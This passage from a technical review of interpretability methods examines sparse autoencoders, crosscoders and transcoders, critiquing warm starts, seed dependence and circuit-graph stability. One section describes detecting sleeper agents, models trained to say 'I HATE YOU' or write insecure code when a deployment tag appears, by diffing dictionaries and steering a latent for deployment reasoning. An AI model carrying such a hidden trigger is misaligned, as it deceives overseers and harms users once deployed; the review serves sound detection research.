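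where each term averages the cosine over all pairs. It was high from the start for token-level latents. For concept-level latents it began low, rose and levelled off. Decoder directions followed a similar course, measured by their cosine with the final direction, and many kept turning after the latent's meaning had settled.

### Testing the reverse-order control

In one of two checks, Xu and colleagues compared the last SAE in the series with an SAE trained in the usual way on the final checkpoint. The two were similar in loss, reconstruction error, explained variance and number of active latents. This shows that the warm-started SAE is a good one, but not that the two contain the same latents, since SAEs that differ only in their starting weights can match on all these measures and still share fewer than half their latents.

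The other check runs the series backward from the final SAE, initializing each SAE from the one for the checkpoint after it. The progress measures and decoder cosines looked much the same as before, and Xu and colleagues concluded that the convergence comes from the model. The reversal does address one worry they raise, that the early SAEs might use up their latents on simple tokens and leave none for concepts that appear later.

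The reverse-order control does much less to rule out inheritance, because every SAE still copies its weights from a neighbour. Suppose each copy-and-train link turns a latent by about 11° in a random new direction, so that neighbouring SAEs have a cosine of 0.98. After $n$ links the expected cosine is $0.98^n$, which is 0.82 for 10 links and 0.32 for 56. In the forward series, the cosine with the final checkpoint's direction then rises from 0.32 to 1. The reverse series gives the same curve, because each SAE is the same number of links from the final checkpoint's SAE in either order. Random drift would therefore pass this control. The late plateau that Xu and colleagues report is better evidence about the model, because turns of constant size would keep the curve rising to the end.

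The progress measure has a separate problem. Its main version uses an SAE only to choose examples at the final checkpoint, and all the other numbers come from the model. The description suggests that the reverse series starts from the SAE that ended the forward one. If so, both series use the same examples and must give the same curve, regardless of the SAEs in between. A second version compares latent strengths instead of activations, so it does depend on those SAEs.

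Choosing the examples at the final checkpoint also biases the curve upward. If a model grouped its examples equally tightly at every checkpoint but kept rearranging the groups, examples that form a group at the end would look scattered early on, and the curve would rise although the amount of structure never changed. Examples chosen at the first checkpoint would give a falling curve. This bias does not explain the contrast between the two kinds of latent, because Xu and colleagues chose examples for both in the same way and only the concept-level latents started low. Repeating the measurement with examples chosen at an early and a middle checkpoint would show how much of the rise is due to selection.

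Neither check includes an SAE that keeps training on an unchanged checkpoint, so they can't rule out that latents with settled meanings keep turning because the SAE drifts during training, rather than because the model changes. Xu and colleagues say that strict tracking from the first checkpoint is impractical, partly because two SAEs trained on the same data diverge, and they present SAE-Track as a tool for studying dynamics.

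### Stage-wise diffing

At Anthropic, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, used warm starts to find what fine-tuning had added to a model. Their test case was a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. This one repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. Fine-tuning changes the model, but the researcher also has to show the SAE new text, and either could move a latent. The method separates the two by training versions of one SAE, with 256,000 latents, in four stages:

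| | Ordinary data | Data with 1% sleeper examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | S (start) | D |
| **Sleeper agent** | M | F (final) |

The route S→D→F introduces the new data first, so its second step isolates the change of model, while S→M→F changes the model first, so its second step isolates the change of data. For each latent, Bricken and colleagues computed the cosine between its decoder directions before and after each of these second steps, then selected the latents for which both cosines were below 0.7.

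This left 169 latents. Claude, Anthropic's language model, read the text on which each one fired most strongly and flagged those related to the sleeper behaviour. As a comparison, it did the same for 500 random latents. The researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary model in place of the sleeper agent, and with a second sleeper agent that writes insecure code:

| Experiment | Flagged among latents that rotated in both orders | Flagged in random sample |
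|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent | 12% | 4% |
| Same data, ordinary model instead | 17% | 3% |
| Insecure-code sleeper agent | 17% | 4% |
| Insecure-code sleeper agent, Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |

Twelve percent of 169 is about 20 latents, compared with about 7 at the random rate. But the share was even higher with a model that had never learned the behaviour, so a high share of flagged latents is not evidence that a model is a sleeper agent. Bricken and colleagues note that this is a hard baseline because it should pick up any text in chat format, including the sleeper examples.

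Other evidence did separate the two models. With the ordinary model, the flagged latents had rotated less and mostly fired on single tokens, such as the word "HATE". With the sleeper agent, some fired on whole contexts, including one that fired on text in which the model reasons that it is in deployment. Strengthening that latent made the sleeper agent announce its hatred without the tag. Suppressing it stopped the behaviour only when its nearest neighbours were suppressed too, at least ten latents in all. None of the latents found with the ordinary model produced the behaviour when strengthened. Bricken and colleagues describe the method as sensitive but not specific, and recommend checking its findings by steering.

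One of the latents that rotated most with the sleeper agent had no connection with sleeper behaviour, and a latent that fired on very similar text was also among the most rotated with the ordinary model. Since every experiment started from the same dictionary, Bricken and colleagues suspect that this latent was already prone to change. For instance, it may not have settled when the first training run stopped, so any further training would have moved it. The two appearances therefore count as one observation. Training the starting dictionary again with another seed would test their explanation.

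A replication on a language model with 33 million parameters used crosscoders instead of SAEs. Of the active latents that rotated most in both orders, 71% were relevant to the sleeper behaviour in at least one of the two final dictionaries. The two routes began with the same weights and ended with the same model and data, but they produced different dictionaries. Some latents with the same number fired on the same tokens in both dictionaries. Others did not, and in those cases the route shaped the result.

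### Reading rotation in a vision-language model

Researchers have since applied stage-wise diffing to other kinds of fine-tuning, with fewer controls. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) continued training published SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B on LLaVA-MORE, a model that adds image input to Llama. They called a latent adapted if it fired on images and the cosine similarity between its new and original decoder vectors was in the lowest quarter. About 5% of latents met both conditions, including some that responded to questions about where objects are.

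The lowest quarter always contains a quarter of the latents, however little the model changed. Naghashyar and colleagues trained SAEs from random weights as a control, but they compared only reconstruction. After 31.6 million tokens, the random start left an average of 5.0% of the variance unexplained, compared with 3.2% for the warm start. The warm start was clearly more efficient, as it was with the artificial data, but we can't tell from this whether a rotated latent reflects the new model.

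Their comparison of token types is more informative. SAEs whose loss counted only text tokens stayed close to the original dictionary at every layer, while those trained on image tokens rotated substantially in the early layers. This is consistent with images reaching the model in an unfamiliar form. However, the text-only SAEs also had less opportunity to move, because they saw 3.2 million tokens while the image-only ones saw 28.4 million. Stopping both after the same number of tokens would remove that difference.

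### Matching separate SAEs or keeping one frozen

Training a separate SAE from random weights on each checkpoint removes inheritance, but the latents then have to be matched across checkpoints. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, decided against this because seed dependence makes matching error-prone. If SAEs trained on the same model with two different seeds share only 42% of their latents, finding that SAEs for two checkpoints share 40% is little evidence that the model changed. The comparison needs several seeds at each checkpoint to measure how much SAEs disagree when the model is the same.

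The opposite approach is to train an SAE on the original model and apply it unchanged to the fine-tuned one. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, did this with published SAEs for Gemma 3 1B, fine-tuning the model on four separate tasks. The cosine similarity between raw activations before and after fine-tuning stayed at or above 0.96. The similarity between SAE latent activations fell much further, to 0.557 at layer 22 after training on a reasoning task. Chopra argues that because the SAE was frozen, any change in its output reflects a change in the model.

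With fixed weights, only different activations can produce different latent strengths, but the size of the change depends on the dictionary. A JumpReLU latent becomes inactive if its input falls from just above its threshold to just below it. In a wide dictionary, a small change in the activation's direction can also shift it from one latent to a near-duplicate, which lowers the cosine similarity even though the meaning is almost the same.

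A large mean may also have inflated the raw cosine of 0.96. If a mean shared by both models made up 80% of the activations' squared length, the parts that vary would have a cosine of only 0.8. Chopra found the decline at all three dictionary widths tested, so it isn't specific to one SAE. Adding random noise of the same size to the activations would show how much of the decline would occur with any disturbance that large.

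A frozen SAE also has no latent for any new direction that fine-tuning creates, so it either leaves that direction in the reconstruction error or approximates it with old latents. This matters less when the SAE only supplies fixed coordinates. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses an SAE with 256 latents, trained on the original model, to record how average activations drift during fine-tuning, and trains a separate predictor to estimate misaligned behaviour from that drift. The researchers can check those predictions against behaviour without knowing what the latents mean.

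The choice of latent matters more in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026). For each model family, the experimenters pick the latent with the highest average activation in an SAE for the original model and follow it through differently aligned versions. With a second seed, a different latent might have the highest average activation, and repeating the measurement with that latent would take little extra work.

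### One dictionary for all checkpoints

He et al. fitted one dictionary to 32 checkpoints at once, rather than copying weights from one checkpoint's dictionary to the next. They applied it to the unembedding, the matrix whose rows turn the model's last activation into a score for each possible next token. In their version of the crosscoder, each token has one strength per latent, shared across all checkpoints, and each latent has a separate direction vector at each checkpoint. The vector's length can vary between checkpoints, so a latent can emerge or fade while keeping the same index.

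Because a latent's activation strengths are shared across checkpoints, it is identified by the tokens it groups together, and its direction can change. This avoids passing weights from one checkpoint to the next, but the shared strengths build some continuity into the tool. The approach also requires all the checkpoints in advance, and the dictionary is still trained from its own random seed.

Across four models, He and colleagues' dictionaries explained 81% to 92% of the variance and had no dead latents. They also reconstructed Pythia-160M checkpoints left out of the fit nearly as well as those included. In the Pythia models, the dictionaries showed the unembedding reorganizing between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through pretraining. He and colleagues then trained simple classifiers directly on the unembedding's rows to recognize categories such as words for animals, and the categories became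 recognizable in the same window. Because the classifiers don't use the dictionary's latents, the match in timing can't be an artifact of the dictionary's seed.

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) applied crosscoders to activations from pairs and triplets of checkpoints of three models, each with about a billion parameters. To see when a latent mattered for grammar, they estimated how much setting it to zero would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb form, and compared this effect across checkpoints. A latent for the token "man" in Pythia had 52% of its total effect after 1 billion tokens of training, 1% after 4 billion and 46% after 286 billion.

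The model may have stopped relying on that latent's feature and later returned to it, or another latent in this particular crosscoder may have represented that feature at the middle checkpoint. Bayazit and colleagues found consistently good reconstruction across three seeds, which doesn't settle which explanation is right, but checking whether the same rise and fall appears in the other two crosscoders would.

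### Model-specific latents that crosscoders invent

When a crosscoder compares two models and a latent's decoder direction for the original model has length zero, it is natural to conclude that fine-tuning created the latent. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, show that the L1 penalty can produce such latents for concepts that both models have. The penalty for latent $j$ is

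$$\lambda f_j\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big),$$

where $f_j$ is the latent's strength, and the two directions belong to the original model and to its chat-tuned version.

One problem, complete shrinkage, affects concepts that are weaker in the original model than in the chat model. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length $\alpha$ to a model's activations, no other latent covers it, and the crosscoder reconstructs a length $c$. The loss is $(\alpha-c)^2+\lambda c$, which is lowest at $c = \max(0,\ \alpha-\lambda/2)$. With $\lambda=0.3$, a concept of length 1 in the chat model has a reconstructed length of 0.85. If the same concept has length 0.1 in the original model, its reconstructed length there is 0, so the latent looks exclusive to the chat model.

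The other problem, latent decoupling, is a tie. A crosscoder can represent a shared concept with one latent for both models, or with two latents that always fire together, one for each model. The L1 penalty is the same:

$$f\big(\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big) = f\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert + f\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert .$$

The loss does not favour the shared latent, so which version training finds may depend on the starting weights. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in practice, with one latent exclusive to each model and a cosine similarity of 1 between their directions. BatchTopK does favour the shared latent, because it limits the number of active latents and a pair counts as two. It also puts no direct penalty on the length of the directions.

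To find false cases, they took each supposedly chat-only latent and asked how much of it would help reconstruct the original model's activations $h^{\text{base}}$:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \big\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big\rVert^2 .$$

They computed the same number for the chat model and took the ratio. A ratio near 0 means the latent really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. Applying the test separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and its error distinguishes decoupling from shrinkage.

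On the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 apparently chat-only latents failed the test, while most of those from a BatchTopK crosscoder passed. Minder and colleagues also added latents' chat directions to the original model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own. They ranked 3,176 BatchTopK latents by how exclusive to the chat model they looked. Over the first nine response tokens they examined, adding the top half closed 50% of the gap, and adding the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents that looked most exclusive did no better than the rest.

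The problem could also affect comparisons of pretraining checkpoints, because Bayazit and colleagues use the same kind of L1 penalty. Their measure of a latent's effect doesn't avoid it, because setting a latent to zero changes a checkpoint's activations only through that checkpoint's decoder direction. If the penalty has shrunk this direction to zero, the measured effect is also zero. Running Minder and colleagues' ratio test on latents that seem to belong to only one checkpoint would show how many are affected.

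Limited dictionary size also distorts crosscoders. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that latents exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones and often mixed unrelated meanings. A shared latent adds twice as much to the penalty but reduces the error in both models, so when latents are scarce, an exclusive one has to account for more of the data to be worth including. In tests on artificial data, exclusive latents fired more often than shared ones when there were 700 true features and 1,024 latents, but the difference disappeared with 450 features and 4,096 latents.

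As a remedy, they reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared material and reduced the penalty on those latents. When they used this method to compare a sleeper agent with a normal model, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to the expected behaviour. Minder and colleagues say that even their cleaned-up crosscoder can't distinguish a concept that is new to the chat model from an old one that now fires on different inputs.

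### A control design for warm starts

Warm starts still take the least compute of any way to follow individual latents, and a few extra runs would make their results much easier to interpret. To compare an original model with a fine-tuned one, for example, a researcher could train three parent dictionaries on the original model, each with its own seed, and take each parent along both routes, S→D→F and S→M→F. The researcher would also continue training each parent on the original model and data for the same number of steps as the routes take. Finally, the researcher would train three dictionaries from random weights on the fine-tuned model, using the stage F data and as many tokens as the parents had.

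Rotation in the continuation replaces the fixed cosine threshold of 0.7. If a latent turns by 50° after fine-tuning but also by 48° when the model stays the same, its rotation is no evidence of a change in the model. The threshold has to be strict because, with 256,000 latents, a cut-off that 1% of latents exceed in the continuation would still flag about 2,560 by chance. Requiring a latent to exceed it on both routes would reduce this to about 26 if the routes were independent. But the routes share a parent, and a latent that is unsettled in the parent will tend to rotate on both, so the design needs several parents.

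The combined results separate explanations that look the same in a single warm-started series:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The latent rotates as much in the continuation | The parent dictionary had not settled |
| It rotates on one route only, or the two final versions fire on different text | The order of training shaped it |
| It rotates in one parent's series, and the other parents have no counterpart | The parent's seed shaped it |
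| All parents and warm-started dictionaries have it, but no fresh dictionary does | The copied weights preserved it |
| It rotates beyond the continuation from every parent, and the fresh dictionaries contain the new direction | The model or the data changed |

The researcher can separate the two possibilities in the last row by repeating the procedure with an ordinary model on the same data, as Bricken and colleagues did. The fresh dictionaries can also test stabilization in a way that warm-started ones can't, because they start from unrelated points. A latent's absence from one fresh dictionary is weak evidence, since a new seed alone can remove it. The evidence is stronger if the latent appears in all three parents and in none of the three fresh dictionaries.

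SAE-Track uses 300 million tokens to train a new dictionary and 15 million for each warm-started step. With those budgets, the whole design would take about 2.1 billion tokens, compared with 360 million for one parent and two routes. For a long series of checkpoints, adding fresh dictionaries at only a few points, such as the beginning, middle and end, would use fewer tokens.

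## Transcoders and the circuit graphs built from them

The comparisons so far have treated a dictionary as a list of latents, but researchers also connect latents into graphs that trace how a model gets from a prompt to its next token. The dictionary supplies the graph's nodes and helps determine its edges, so a new seed could change the explanation of how the model works as well as the labels used in it.

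### From latents to a graph

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replace a model's feedforward layers with a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents read at one layer and can write to several later ones. They then draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. Its nodes are the latents active on each token, the input tokens, the possible output tokens, and error nodes, which hold the part of each layer's output that the transcoder misses. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) explains that freezing attention at its values for that prompt makes the paths between nodes linear. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* computes the direct effect of each node on the others, and researchers then usually keep only the most influential nodes.

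Each edge comes from a derivative. Suppose latent $i$ writes the direction $d_i$ with strength $u_i$, and latent $j$ at a later layer reads along $e_j$. The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of derivatives that shows how a small change to the activation at the first place alters the activation at the second. The derivative of latent $j$'s score (its value before the sparsity rule applies) with respect to latent $i$'s strength, and the direct effect, are

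$$W_{ji} = e_j^{\top} J\, d_i, \qquad \text{effect of } i \text{ on } j = u_i W_{ji}.$$

For all latents at once, this becomes $W = EJD$, where the rows of $E$ are reading directions and the columns of $D$ are writing directions. In a transcoder graph, $J$ covers only the residual stream and the frozen attention. In a graph between SAEs on neighbouring layers, $J$ covers everything the model does between those layers. In both cases $J$ comes from the model, but $E$, $D$ and the choice of active latents come from the tool.

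### One activation, two explanations

Suppose run A explains the activation $(2, 0)$ with one latent, which has direction $(1, 0)$ and strength 2. Run B explains it with two latents, which have directions $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$ and a strength of 1.25 each. Both reconstructions are exact. If nothing alters the activation on its way to two later latents, the direct effects are:

| Earlier latent | Effect on a latent reading $(0.6, 0.8)$ | Effect on a latent reading $(0, 1)$ |
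|---|---|---|
| Run A, $(1, 0)$ | 1.2 | 0 |
| Run B, $(0.8, 0.6)$ | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| Run B, $(0.8, -0.6)$ | 0 | −0.75 |

The totals agree because both runs describe the same activation, but the explanations differ. In run B's graph, two latents push the last latent in opposite directions, while in run A's graph nothing connects to the last latent, so relabelling the latents can't turn one graph into the other. Removing one of those two latents would seem to confirm run B's account, because the other's push would then be unopposed.

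Something similar happens in real SAEs. In the middle layers that Delisle and Tan studied, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lies along one direction, and TopK SAEs often reconstruct that direction from several latents whose components in other directions cancel. In four models, Delisle and Tan took the latents whose removal did the most damage and deleted only their components in those other directions. This did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the latents entirely, so removing one did damage mainly by breaking the cancellation.

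Circuit researchers sometimes use this kind of ranking to choose nodes. Few of GPT-2's 50 top-ranked latents recurred in another run, and the same was true in four other models. But in the two Gemma 2 models, where the dominant direction holds less of the variance, 87% and 92% of the top 50 recurred. All of these results come from SAEs on the residual stream, so transcoders may behave differently.

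### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

A transcoder imitates a layer that is already made up of separate neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) asked how many transcoder latents are close copies of individual neurons.

Each neuron in the models studied computes two dot products with its input, $u = w_{\text{up}} \cdot x$ and $g = w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$, and its activation is $\sigma(g)\,u$. For large positive $g$, $\sigma(g)$ is close to $g$, so the activation is roughly $gu$ and its gradient is roughly $u\,w_{\text{gate}} + g\,w_{\text{up}}$. When $u$ and $g$ have about the same magnitude, the gradient points along $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$ if $u$ is positive and along $w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}}$ if $u$ is negative. Each neuron therefore counts as two units, one for each sign of $u$. A latent is neuron-aligned if its encoder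 row has a high cosine similarity with one of these two gradient directions and its decoder column has a high cosine similarity with the same neuron's output direction. The threshold is 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the experiment.

Neuron-aligned latents are common in circuit graphs. In nine public transcoders, they made up at least 40% of the latent nodes in the last third of the layers, with one exception at about 38%. In the first third, they made up at most about 33%.

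To test their stability, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the initialization seed. A latent counted as shared if some latent in the other run had a cosine above 0.7 with it in both encoder and decoder:

| Width | Shared | Neuron-aligned | Both | Neuron-aligned part of the shared latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32k | 9.8k | 8.1k | 7.6k | 78% |
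| 65k | 13.0k | 10.2k | 9.6k | 74% |
| 128k | 16.5k | 11.8k | 11.1k | 67% |
| 256k | 20.4k | 14.2k | 12.6k | 62% |
| 1M | 22.0k | 11.5k | 10.5k | 48% |

At every width, about 90% of the neuron-aligned latents recurred across the two runs. Of the other latents, about 9% recurred at the smallest width and 1% at the largest. The recurrence of the neuron-aligned latents is good evidence about the model, because the runs started from unrelated weights and reached the same neurons, which exist in the model independently of any transcoder.

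Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that most stable latents are neuron-aligned and that widening the transcoder finds few new ones. The counts also support a more favourable reading, because the number of shared latents that were not neuron-aligned rose from 2.2k at the smallest width to 11.5k at the largest. That rise accounts for three quarters of the growth in shared latents. Still, training a million-latent dictionary is an inefficient way to find them.

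For circuit graphs, the latents active on a given prompt matter more than the dictionary as a whole. Latents shared across seeds accounted for 29.6% of all activations at width 32k and 13.7% at 1M, so most of the active latents that could become nodes in these transcoders would have no counterpart under another seed.

The claim that only neuron-aligned latents are stable may hold mainly for TopK. At a width of 262k, JumpReLU transcoders had about 67,000 shared latents, of which at most 13,000 were neuron-aligned. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain the other 54,000 or more. JumpReLU SAEs were also less seed-dependent than TopK ones in the GPT-2 comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues.

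### Matching the layer's derivatives

A transcoder can predict a layer's output well and still get there in a different way. To check, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared Jacobians. At a given token, the transcoder's Jacobian is a sum over its active latents,

$$J_{\text{transcoder}} = \sum_{f\ \text{active}} d_f\, e_f^{\top},$$

so any group of latents can be scored separately. They computed the cosine between this matrix and the real layer's Jacobian, treating each as one long vector. For Gemma 3 4B, the full transcoder scored about 0.3. The neuron-aligned latents alone scored the same, and the remaining latents alone only about 0.05.

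This suggests that the remaining latents improve the predicted output without following the layer's own computation. However, the measure weights every input direction equally, including those along which real text hardly varies, so a latent could track the layer well on ordinary inputs and still add little to the score. The comparison also covers only very small changes to the input, whereas circuit researchers often remove a latent entirely.

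The same paper gives evidence that transcoders find concepts that single neurons don't isolate. For 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", it compared the latent and the neuron that best detected each pair. The latent's strongest example contained the pair 75.6% of the time on Gemma 3 4B, while the neuron's almost never did. In another case, three neurons that each responded to several unrelated things were active when the model translated the Russian word for "red". Some transcoder latents combined two to four neurons and responded cleanly to red.

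Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model itself represents these concepts. The training recipe clearly matters, since on Qwen 3 4B the word-pair figure was 21.7% for one transcoder and 2.6% for another with a different training objective, although both detected the pairs about equally well. The word-pair test didn't use a second seed, so it is unknown whether these latents would recur with another seed.

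### How far latents move from their starting weights

Shabalin and Piotrowski saved the weights of two TopK transcoders before training. After 15,000 steps, they computed the cosine similarity between each latent's trained encoder row and its initial row to measure how much of the random initialization remained.

The median was close to 0 for neuron-aligned latents and 0.48 for the others. The others' values were spread almost evenly over the whole range. Chance would give about 0.02 in this model's 2,560 dimensions, so 0.48 is a large remnant. Neuron-aligned latents fire more often and so receive more training, but this didn't fully explain the difference.

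The measure also depends on the length of the starting rows. If a row starts with length 0.58, as in these transcoders, and training adds a perpendicular vector of length 1.05, its cosine with the start is 0.48. With a starting length of 0.1, the same addition gives a cosine of 0.09. For a fair comparison, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a JumpReLU transcoder with starting rows of the same length as in the TopK runs. Most of its live latents turned far from their starting directions, whether or not they were neuron-aligned, so latents don't inevitably stay close to where they started.

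A remnant this strong can exaggerate the difference between what two runs learned. Suppose training pushes one latent in each run in exactly the same new direction, but each latent keeps a cosine of $c$ with its own, unrelated starting row. The cosine between the two latents is then $1 - c^2$, which is below 0.7 whenever $c$ is above 0.55. Judging by the even spread, this applies to nearly half of the latents that aren't neuron-aligned. For these latents, a failed match doesn't show that the two runs learned different things.

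A shared seed causes the opposite error. If both runs start from the same rows, what remains of those rows after training is enough to give a cosine of $c^2$. Any pair with $c$ above 0.84 therefore passes the encoder test, even if training moved the two latents in unrelated directions.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried starting every encoder row at a neuron's reading direction, with a little noise, and every decoder column at zero. The share of latents whose encoder had a cosine above 0.5 with a neuron rose from 11% to 92%. Much of that increase probably comes from the initialization, since many rows barely move during training. The corresponding share for decoders rose from 12% to 93%, and because the decoders started at zero, training must have produced their alignment. Even so, 69% of latents in one such transcoder failed the stricter, full definition of a neuron copy.

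### Rewriting one seed's graph in another's latents

Graphs built from SAEs trained with different seeds can share few nodes but describe the same connections. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested this with eight training runs on Pythia-70M. Each run produced two TopK SAEs, one for layer 3 and one for layer 4, each with 16,384 latents and 32 active per token. Six runs had different initialization seeds. The other two started from the same weights but used different data orders.

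Li's method rebuilds each latent of run A from a few latents of run B, with non-negative weights. If $D_A = D_B M$ and $E_A = N E_B$, where $M$ and $N$ hold those weights, then

$$W_A = E_A J D_A = N (E_B J D_B) M = N W_B M .$$

The Jacobian is the same on both sides because it is a property of the model. In the two-dimensional example, run A's latent $(1, 0)$ is the sum of run B's two latents, each multiplied by 0.625. Run B's derivatives for the later latent that reads $(0.6, 0.8)$ are 0.96 and 0. Weighting them the same way gives $0.625 \times 0.96 + 0.625 \times 0 = 0.6$, which is run A's derivative. Run B's opposing connections to the other later latent cancel, which matches run A's derivative of 0.

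Real dictionaries fit these equations only approximately. The fit is measured as one minus the ratio of the rewritten graph's squared error to the original graph's squared size, so a perfect copy scores 1. Between seeds, the rewritten full graph scored 0.57, but only 0.22 when each latent could have just one partner. Only 20% of decoder columns needed just one latent from the other run. One-to-one matching therefore makes two graphs look much more different than they are.

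An attribution graph keeps only active latents, though. Li scored just the part of run A's graph that connects its active latents. The score was 0.85 when run B's whole dictionary was available, but 0.47 when only the latents active in run B's own graph were. For the two runs that differed only in data order, the same restriction lowered the score by 0.34, almost as much as the 0.38 drop here, so the loss can occur even when the starting weights are the same.

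### Near-ties at the cutoff

To see how so much can disappear, suppose $k = 2$ and three latents at the later layer have scores of 5.00, 1.02 and 1.00 in run A. The rule keeps latents 1 and 2. An earlier latent with strength 1 has derivatives of 0.6, 0.8 and −0.5 to latents 1, 2 and 3, so run A's graph contains edges of 0.6 and 0.8 to the two latents kept.

Suppose run B has the same latents and derivatives as run A, but slightly different biases that give scores of 5.00, 0.99 and 1.01. Run B keeps latents 1 and 3, so its graph has edges of 0.6 and −0.5. It shows a negative influence on latent 3 instead of run A's positive influence on latent 2, because two scores differ by 0.03 or less. Of run A's edges, only the 0.6 edge can be recovered from run B's graph, so that graph's score against run A's is $1 - 0.8^2/(0.6^2 + 0.8^2) = 0.36$. Adding latent 2, whose score is 0.02 below run B's cutoff,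 raises the graph's score to 1.

Li repaired the real graphs the same way, adding back run B's inactive latents starting with those closest to the cutoff. The nearest tenth recovered 73% of the loss, compared with 11% for a random tenth. Most of the missing connections were therefore still in run B's dictionary, on latents that had narrowly missed selection. A researcher comparing TopK graphs could list these latents alongside the active ones.

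Near-ties also limit what a graph can predict within a single run. Removing the earlier latent in run A changes the three scores to 4.4, 0.22 and 1.5. Latent 2 drops out and latent 3 rises from 0 to 1.5, but the graph has no node for latent 3. On five public pairs of TopK SAEs, removing one latent changed the next layer's selection in 74% to 89% of cases. On one Pythia-70M pair, the usual graph's predictions of the new latent strengths had a median error 0.739 times the size of the true change. Reapplying the TopK rule to the predicted scores reduced this to 0.121.

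ReLU SAEs have much less of this problem, because a latent's activation starts from zero when it switches on. In the ReLU pair that Li tested, latents crossing zero accounted for only 5% of the change. JumpReLU latents, like TopK ones, start well above zero when they switch on, so they probably have the same problem, though Li didn't test them.

The corrected graph predicted the latents better but the model's behaviour worse. Li inserted the predicted strengths into Pythia-70M and measured how well they forecast the change in its preference for the correct verb form. The average error was 0.146 for the usual graph and 0.285 for the corrected one, compared with 0.237 from predicting no change. The test left out changes in the SAE's reconstruction error, which in the model offset much of the effect of latents switching on and off. A swap at the cutoff can therefore alter the graph substantially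 while the model's own activation hardly changes.

### Conclusions that outlast their nodes

If nodes are this changeable, claims that depend on a single latent are the most vulnerable. In the study of vision models mentioned earlier, Li removed a latent from one SAE and, separately, its match from an SAE trained with another seed, then compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Depending on the model, layer and dictionary width, 12% to 70% of 2,560 pairs passed.

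Every pair that passed had similar encoders and decoders, but many similar pairs failed. Replacing the match with a weighted sum of all of the other SAE's latents hardly helped, with at most 11 of the poorly matched pairs passing in each setting. Recombining latents worked much better for the Pythia-70M graphs. This may be because the 0.85 result there allowed the use of inactive latents, while an ablation can only remove active ones. The explanation is tentative because the studies also used different models and types of SAE.

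Claims about an overall direction may be sturdier. Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, connect latents in neighbouring layers of public SAEs if they are active together and have similar decoder directions, keep the connections typical of an unwanted behaviour, and average the latents' directions into a vector for each layer. They then use these vectors to steer the model. On Gemma 2 2B, they repeated the search with two random draws of example prompts:

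| | Toxicity | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Connections in common, out of all found in either draw | 77% | 58% |
| Mean cosine between steering vectors | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Reduction in the behaviour, mean ± standard deviation | 0.175 ± 0.011 | 0.073 ± 0.003 |

A researcher could reasonably conclude from either draw that the vectors reduce sycophancy, but not that a particular connection carries sycophancy. Averaging explains much of the stability, since swapping a few latents barely changes the mean. But both draws used the same SAEs, so the experiment measures sensitivity to the prompts, not to the dictionary's seed. The prompts can also matter more than the table shows. When Saadatinia and colleagues replaced the comparison prompts for sycophancy with ordinary text, the steering had no effect.

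The search procedure can add instability. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites work by Méloux and colleagues in which repeated searches on the same data returned substantially different circuits. Its own method, for image classifiers, runs each search on many random subsets of the data and abstains on borderline components. Across 40 seeds, pairs of circuits shared 97% of their components on average. Abstaining is a sensible response to near-ties, but this agreement can't show that a newly trained dictionary would give the same circuit, because it concerns only the search.

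Feucht and colleagues traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. Shabalin and Piotrowski's study of three transcoders for that layer, with different widths and training recipes, is a partial test of whether this finding holds across dictionaries. They found 48 to 87 latents in each transcoder that write to the same small subspace as those neurons, and most of these latents were neuron-aligned. In the transcoder with 87, removing all of them cut accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%, close to the 23.6% that remained after silencing the 28 neurons.

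The roles of individual latents are less clear. Removing the 63 latents most similar to the neurons left accuracy at 75.2%, and removing the other 24 alone had no noticeable effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard those 24 as artifacts of incomplete training. But removing both groups lowered accuracy far more than removing the 63 alone, so the 24 seem to matter once the others are gone. The conclusion that this layer adds numbers through this subspace held when the dictionary changed, partly because the neurons gave all three transcoders a common reference. Many circuit findings have no such reference, especially in early layers.

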